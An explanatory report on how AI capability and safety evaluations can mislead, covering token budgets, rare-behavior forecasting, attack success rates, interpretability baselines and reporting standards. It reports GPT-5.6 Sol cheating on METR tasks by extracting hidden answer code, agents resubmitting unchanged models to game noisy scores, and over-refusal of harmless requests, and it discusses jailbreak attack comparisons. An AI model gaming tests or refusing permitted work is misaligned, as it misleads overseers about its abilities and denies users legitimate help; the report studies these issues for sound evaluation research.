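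The token budget affects a model's estimated ability and the apparent speed of progress. For the most capable models, AISI estimates a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the set AISI described in May takes only 12 hours. For models released over the past year, the upward trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, for example, a trend 60% steeper doubles them in about 2.9 months.

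A fixed token budget probably hides more of newer models' ability, because they can do longer tasks, which need more tokens. AISI also says that newer models gain more from additional tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, though it too reports that the largest useful budget has grown over time. On either account, an old budget becomes less suitable for a rule-out test as models improve.

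### One long attempt or ten short ones

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large budget is better spent on one long attempt or several short ones. The researchers, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same simple harness and ran repeated attempts on five benchmarks.

The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget above the level that other evaluators typically use. The last two columns compare one attempt that has the whole budget with ten attempts that share it:

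| Benchmark | Increase in budget (tokens) | Gain | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3% | 70.1% |
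| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7% | 72.0% |

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, shows why an evaluator should vary both. Longer attempts barely helped, so someone who changed only the token budget might conclude that the models had reached their limit. Ten separate attempts raised the success rate by 28 points. (HealthBench awards partial credit, and for the last two columns McFadyen and colleagues counted a score above the median as a success.)

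On the programming and mathematics benchmarks, several short attempts did better than one long attempt only when the total budget was large enough to give each a reasonable length. On FrontierMath, this took a total of 9 to 10 million tokens for ten attempts, and three of the newer models still did better with one long attempt at the full budget. The FrontierMath results are less reliable than the others because they cover only 12 problems.

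Knowing whether an answer is correct also makes repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers within the same attempt. This raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the models were told after each submission whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. An attempt counted as successful if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so a user without an answer key would have gained less.

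To check whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a score rises from 40% to 42% between 25 and 50 million tokens, g is 6.6, well above the cutoff of 1 for weak growth. For all ten models examined on AISI's shorter cyber tasks, g was still above the cutoff at 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

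A model can have a small g without having reached its limit. The share of complete attacks on The Last Ones stays at zero up to 30 million tokens, so this check would find no growth at 10 million. The average number of completed steps rises before then, which is a good reason to measure partial progress. A different harness could also raise scores where the curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods to keep the comparison consistent and describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

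### Forecasting rare behavior

A popular model receives more requests after release than any test can include. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore try to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested Claude models.

For each request, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behavior. Collecting one answer per request shows only whether that answer was harmful. With the probabilities, an evaluator can distinguish a request with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful answer from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if neither has produced a harmful answer yet.

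If n requests have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

With 10,000 requests that each have a probability of 0.01%, this is 63%.

The requests with the highest probabilities often contribute most of the risk, and a larger set of requests will usually contain worse ones. To predict how quickly the highest probability grows with the number of requests, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, then extend it to estimate the score of the worst request in a much larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, predicts such a line under fairly general conditions.

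Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have a probability of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a probability of at least 0.1%. Extending the line through these two points gives:

| Number of requests | Predicted probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A developer could use 1,000 test requests to predict that a million requests will include some that each have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing a harmful answer.

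To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. They made predictions from small random samples and compared them with the results in larger ones. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close. Some errors were much larger, and the average error corresponded to a factor of about 50. In a safety test, predicting too low is usually more dangerous than predicting too high. The method's predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

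Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because a developer can calculate this without generating many answers. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers collected 100 or 500 answers per request and looked for a telltale word. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that later requests resemble those in the test, which isn't true when attackers adapt after failed attempts. The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so a few unusual requests can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues checked predictions for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas a popular model may receive billions of requests. Developers can use the method to find a risk that an ordinary test would miss, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that a model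 is safe.

### When attack success rates are not comparable

Developers often summarize the strength of a model's safeguards with an attack success rate. Some evaluators try each harmful request once, while others make many attempts and count the request as a success if any works. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates often measure different things and can't show which model is safer or which attack is stronger.

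In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The new attack generated 392 answers per request, and a program chose the most promising. The older attack produced one final answer. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer among 392 is 98%. The new attack might still be better, but a fair comparison would have to give both the same number of attempts.

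Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, but settings that made the answers more varied raised the success rate for the best of 49 answers. The harmful answers became more evenly spread over the requests, as in the example of two models with the same 2% average. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that, in programming, the best setting for one attempt produced too little variety for 100 attempts.

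Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks beat simple repetition. Earlier researchers had compared 17 attacks, using about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline of one attempt at the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues made 50 attempts at each unaltered request. On one version of Llama 2, repetition alone worked for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best attack and well above the rates for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is uncertain, but the single-attempt baseline had clearly made the attacks look more useful than they were.

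A judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful. If the true attack success rate is α, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

measured rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe models that receive different scores:

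| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both models, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. An evaluator who knows the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each model can correct the measured rate by subtracting FPR and dividing the result by TPR − FPR, which gives 50% for both models. To estimate TPR and FPR, people have to check a sample of answers from each model.

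Judge errors matter even more when an evaluator counts the best of many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers at random. After 392 attempts per request, the measured attack success rate would be 98%. A real judge's errors may be correlated across similar answers, so the effect could be smaller. Evaluators should still check the apparent successes before concluding that repeated attempts have broken a safeguard.

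A safety test can also include unsuitable requests. The study of 17 attacks included ten requests that supposedly violated OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly violate the rules, answering seven might, and answering two would be acceptable. A model that answered those two would look less safe even though its answers were acceptable.

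### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat attempts in which a model breaks the rules of the test. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

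The result depended mainly on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a single task, of which two succeed honestly, three fail honestly and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator excludes those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The differences in METR's results are even larger because a time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks.

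METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a figure of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is close to the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 and below that for Claude Mythos. But this method understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives 270 hours, which reflects how well the model can get a passing result by any means. That could matter to someone studying how models exploit faulty systems, but it doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of software work.

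Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Fixing and rerunning the faulty tasks would give better evidence than any of the three calculations. The wording of the instructions could also matter, since METR believes it affects how often models cheat.

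METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. It still concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

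## Comparing safety methods with each other, 2024–2026

Score ceilings, weak baselines and selected results can also distort comparisons between methods for making models safer or easier to inspect. Safety training changes a model's weights, steering changes its internal activity while it writes, and unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge. Interpretability tools translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand.

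### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities and with the computation used in training. If the correlation with capability were 0.9, for example, capability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores between models. With such a correlation, a developer could present a more capable model as progress in safety, hence the paper's title. Ren and colleagues want safety research to pursue goals that can be measured separately from general capability.

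A safety score that correlates strongly with general capability can still be accurate, since a model that knows more may really make fewer false claims. But a difference in that score between two models is weak evidence about their safety training. Testing the same model with and without a safety method avoids most of this problem.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). They excluded any benchmark on which the untrained model scored below 5%, because such a low score may come from a missing ability rather than unsafe behavior.

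### Ceilings and needless refusals

They also excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model already scored 90% or more. Their benchmarks had about 200 test examples on average. If a method halves a model's failures on a test of that size, a rise in score from 50% to 75% is more than five standard errors, but a rise from 95% to 97.5% is only 1.3 and could easily be chance.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used small models with 2 to 7 billion weights and, for each kind of failure, chose the one with the most room for improvement. This makes gains easier to measure, but the results come from models that fail often. Picking the lowest baseline may also exaggerate the gains slightly, because part of a low score can be bad luck.

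A model can also get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests by refusing everything. Suppose model A refuses all 200 harmful requests on a test and model B refuses 198, so they are practically tied. On 200 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, A refuses 80 and B refuses 6. A is therefore much less useful to its users, which the harmful requests alone would not show.

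Chen, Wen and Kirchner specified that their jailbreak audits should not reward blanket refusal, and in experiments on larger models they rejected methods that increased refusals of harmless requests. In the main experiments, they also tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and disqualified a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's.

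That last check was lenient. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scores fell for the reported methods on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, including jailbreaks and deception. Every method still passed, because the check caught only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that the reported methods preserve general capability, while the retitled version says they largely preserve it. IFEval doesn't show how much of the loss, if any, came from needless refusals.

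### Simple baselines on AxBench

The clearest evidence about weak baselines comes from research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. An SAE is a small network trained to break these activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept, such as baseball or deception, so that they could detect the concept by watching the feature or steer the model towards it by strengthening the feature.

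In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The simplest steering baseline prompted the model to include the concept, using a prompt written by another language model. Another baseline, difference-in-means, takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. Researchers can add the resulting direction to the model's activations.

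A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

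| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

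Prompting scored more than five times as high as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on steering. Difference-in-means also beat SAEs, but by a smaller margin, winning about 59% of direct comparisons.

Unequal tuning does not explain why prompting beat steering. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths using five instructions, then scored it on five others. Prompting had no strength to adjust and produced one answer per instruction. Prompting won with less tuning of this kind, so by the rule for unequal budgets in *Show Your Work*, tuning it more would not change the result.

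The methods had unequal information. Difference-in-means used 144 labeled examples per concept, whereas SAEs learn their features without labels, and a language model then describes each feature. Wu and colleagues say these descriptions are often shallow, which partly explains the poor results. When they used the labeled examples to choose SAE features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve.

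The detection test may also be too easy. Counting words did about as well as the better SAE method, because the language model that wrote the test texts left recognizable patterns in its word choice. A score above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model being studied.

### Replies from defenders of sparse autoencoders

Two replies argue that AxBench used the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, which is a poor guide to whether strengthening it will change the model's output. They report that choosing features by their influence on the output closes most of the gap.

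In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. They looked for features active in posts with a particular tag, removed those with little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tuned the procedure on one layer of the model and seven of the eleven websites, and held out another layer and the other four websites for testing. On several websites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but they did worse than prompting.

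This shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average. It is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen used the published LoRA score instead of testing LoRA on the new concepts. Those concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen also started with the features and kept the pairs that matched best, whereas a safety researcher usually starts with a concept, such as deception, and needs a feature for it.

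Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 steering strengths for each feature. They say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so this difference probably doesn't explain the better results.

Finding a good feature to steer with, and a good strength, still takes a lot of testing. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores does not give the best steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) try to predict from an SAE's weights how strongly each feature needs to be amplified, which would avoid testing many strengths. The strongest rank correlation they found was −0.55, so the predictions can narrow the search but not replace it.

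Defenders also question the choice of task. Jørgensen and Hansen call prompting a hard baseline to match because developers train models to follow prompts. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at acting on concepts researchers already know, but argues they are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. AxBench gives every method a list of concepts in advance, so it can't test this claim.

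### Probes and a stronger baseline

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Safety researchers could use one to detect deceptive behavior. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features than on the activations themselves. It used 113 datasets and five baseline methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, and tried ten settings for each method.

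One study simulated two researchers, one who could use only baseline methods and one who could also use sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes. For each dataset, each researcher picked the method with the best validation score and reported its score on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Adding a method can lower test scores if it sometimes gets the best validation score by luck.

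Kantamneni and colleagues found no meaningful advantage from SAEs with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, difficult conditions in which they had expected SAEs to help more. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

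Kantamneni and colleagues first compared many SAEs by their average test scores and kept the types that did best. Such selection can inflate a method's results, so the SAEs' failure to beat the baselines is more convincing.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. It combined each feature's activity over all the tokens in a text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the combined version on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then added a baseline that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline.

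In a partial exception, one SAE feature helped reveal mislabeled sentences in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Logistic regression also found such sentences, but the feature matched the corrected labels considerably more often on the mislabeled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues also mention an unlearning study by Farrell and colleagues, in which changing SAE features removed knowledge about bioweapons less effectively than baseline methods did.

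### Which differences survive a new seed

Researchers who design new kinds of SAE need to know whether one is better than another. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the metrics in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for this purpose. He evaluated the same SAE five times with different seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to show a real difference:

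minimum difference = 2.78 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 · s.

Here s is the standard deviation of the five scores, √2 accounts for comparing two noisy scores, and 2.78 is the 95% cutoff when s comes from five runs. For one version of a metric called targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094 and the minimum difference was 0.083, so a second SAE would have to score almost twice as high. For a test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, the average was 0.800 and the minimum difference was only 0.008.

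Chanin then trained four similar variants of an SAE from three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 metrics could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven measure how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations, not whether its features are meaningful. On nine of the other 27 metrics (33%), each seed gave a different winner. Winners picked at random would all differ 37.5% of the time, so a researcher who trained each variant once could easily have reported a variant that won because of its seed.

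Even a repeatable score may not show that an SAE has learned anything useful. In two versions of SAEBench's metrics, scores fell as training continued, as if an untrained SAE were better. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. Because the partly random versions scored about as well, an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that a new SAE design has learned useful features.

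### The best of about 150 training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents searched for methods far more systematically than most human researchers could. For each kind of failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed methods and trained a small model for about 30 minutes per method. They could see the scores and one another's code, and they continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped. They produced 1,601 methods in total, or roughly 150 scored methods per failure.

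The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. On each, their score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 40%, 60% and 90% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 60%. If it closed none of the gap on one of them, it would score zero, so a large gain on one benchmark cannot hide a failure on another.

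It does not remove the upward bias from taking the best of many scores, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. As a rough calculation, suppose a method raises the score from 50% to 80% on each of four benchmarks with 200 questions, closing 60% of the gap. The standard error of that 60% is about 2.8 percentage points. If 150 methods were all equally good, the best would be expected to appear to close about 67.5% of the gap, which is 7.5 points too high. The real methods differed in quality, which reduces the bias, but variation between training runs could increase it.

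The agents could also exploit this noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its kind of failure, and none became a reported method.

Held-out benchmarks provide better evidence. Each failure had one that the agents never saw, and the method that scored highest on the other benchmarks beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. Some held-out benchmarks were closely related to the ones the agents had optimized for. The one for power seeking, for example, used different games from the same collection.

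Chen, Wen and Kirchner then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer independently test the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents situations, converses with the model under test and judges its behavior. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and conversation length, so the gains were not just luck. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and any blind spots it had would affect both roles.

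### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is not direct

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

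In Anthropic's summary of the study, the automated researchers' lead over human researchers depends heavily on which results are compared. According to a chart caption, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The first figure is an average of the best results from several automated runs, while the second is an average of six individual proposals. According to the text, Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which puts that proposal at roughly 62% to 71%, depending on how one reads the percentage. Comparing the best result from each group therefore reduces the lead from 65 percentage points to between 14 and 20.

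Being able to revise also helped the agents pass the capability check, because they could discard methods that failed it and try again, while a human idea that failed scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and improved on the untrained model. The comparison with human ideas also used the benchmarks that the agents had been optimizing, so the fresh tests show only that the agents' methods improved on the untrained model.

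The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If their attempts were evenly spaced over the 48 hours, that is about 20 attempts, so their early methods usually did worse than the best human one. The experiment supports the claim that agents with many attempts can beat untested human proposals, but it doesn't show that their individual ideas are better.

For someone with a fixed budget, the comparison is fairer than it looks. An agent costs about $4 per hour in model fees, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. The researchers received $150 per hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours. These figures exclude the processors used for training, which researchers would also need if they could run experiments.

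Chen, Wen and Kirchner compared 30 new runs in which agents started from a human idea with another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well, and this is much stronger evidence than a single pair of runs would give. They tested the parts of the agents' setup with only one run per condition, and they call those results only suggestive. Removing the shared forum lowered the score from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%.

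In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best set closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Unlike in the experiments on small models, the agents optimized the Petri score directly, so it was not an independent test. The released model went through Anthropic's full safety training, which covers more than the ten failures in the audit.

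All these experiments depend on benchmarks or audits that can identify a safer model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers research tasks whose results neither people nor AI agents can reliably check. It argues that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing case for a model's safety that contains serious undetected errors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure.

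## Reporting standards for AI evaluations, 2024–2026

Many misleading comparisons are easy to spot once the reader knows how many runs the authors did, which settings they tried and how uncertain the result is. Since 2024, researchers and government institutes have proposed several standards for reporting this information in AI evaluations. Some explain how to calculate uncertainty, while others cover what a developer should publish or how an evaluator should run a test.

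### Standard errors for related questions

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger set of possible questions and recommends reporting a standard error with every score. The usual formula assumes that the questions are independent. They are not independent in a reading test with several questions about each text, because a model that misunderstands the text may get all of them wrong.

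Miller recommends a clustered standard error for such tests. It first adds up the deviations from the average within each group of related questions, then squares and adds the group totals:

SE = √(Σ_groups (Σ_questions (s − s̄))²) / n.

Here s is the score on one question (0 or 1), s̄ is the average score and n is the number of questions. Suppose a test has 20 texts with five questions each, and a model gets all five right on ten texts and all five wrong on the other ten. Its score is 50%. The usual standard error for 100 questions is 5 percentage points, but the clustered one is 11.2 points. That is the same as for 20 independent questions, because the other four questions about each text added no information.

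Miller also recommends paired comparisons, which Johnson had recommended for heuristics. If only model A solves b of the n questions and only model B solves c of them, the difference between their scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If two models score 83% and 80% on the same 500 questions, a reader who knows only those scores would calculate a standard error of about 2.4 points for the 3-point difference, which could easily be chance. But if the better model solves 25 questions that the other misses, and the other solves 10 that the better model misses, the standard error is only 1.2 points and the difference is probably real. This calculation requires both models' results on each question, so publishing those results is more useful than publishing a standard error for each model.

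A standard error does not correct for selection. The best score from ten runs can have a small standard error and still overestimate the model's average score. The usual formula also gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which wrongly suggests that the model could never fail.

### STREAM and its 28 criteria

Developers usually publish the results of safety tests in a system card, also called a model report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, and a report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

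These criteria are the most relevant to repeated runs, tuning and ceilings:

- **Summary statistics.** The report gives the statistics that best represent the model's performance and briefly justifies the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect the mean and the maximum to be the most informative in most cases.
- **Uncertainty and runs.** The report gives a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs.
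- **Elicitation.** The report describes the prompts, tools, harness and sampling method, including any selection of the best of several answers. Full credit also requires the limits on time or tokens and settings such as temperature.
- **Alternative conditions.** The report gives results under other important test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or says that nobody tested any.
- **Rule-out scores.** The report gives the score range that would show that a capability is absent or present, and says whether the developer chose it before or after the test.

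McCaslin and colleagues want evaluations to report the maximum result because a single dangerous answer can matter even when the average is harmless. They also want the mean because it describes typical behavior. Reporting both, with the number of runs, solves most of the problem Johnson saw in tables of best results.

In one example from their sample text, an invented model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when the evaluator also raises the token and time limits and takes the best of five answers. Without another row in the table, readers can't tell whether the last gain of 11.1 points came from longer attempts or just from more of them.

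STREAM covers the reporting of evaluations, not their quality. McCaslin and colleagues say a report can comply even if its evaluations are badly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to see the flaws. They therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the STREAM standard with OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as separate rules for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to a single test.

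| | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met per test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | at most 11 of 23 | at most 5 of 19 |
| Confidence intervals for the virology test | no | no | yes |
| Human expert scores for the virology test | yes | yes | no |
| Full details of elicitation | no | no | no |

Reed and colleagues found that 8 of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met at best. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another. The Gemini report had the confidence intervals that the other two lacked, and the missing expert scores were available in published papers.

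None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They included no sample questions and did not state what results would have changed their conclusions. They gave basic information about elicitation but not the full details, so readers can't tell whether a low score on a rule-out test reflects the model's ability or a poor prompt. Reed and colleagues suspect that developers may have left out details that could help attackers or competitors.

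An example from Reed and colleagues shows how the choice of test version can hide progress. The o3 report gave scores of 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been saturated. Readers would hardly have suspected this from a score of 59%, and OpenAI could not have warned them that its method differed from the one SecureBio recommends, because SecureBio published that method after the o3 report.

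All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, at least two of them graded independently before discussing their disagreements, and they settled a few grades by majority vote. They also let the companies comment on the results. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so the average report was probably worse. The results describe spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison for newer models. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time.

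### Guidance from governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of its guidance, called AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. (The NIST center that wrote it has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.)

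According to dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026), the draft recommends documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget for comparing agents. A common budget makes models comparable, but AISI's cyber tests showed that it can be far too small to rule out a capability.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on NIST's work and still linked to the initial draft. The Network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks with automatic grading. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents.

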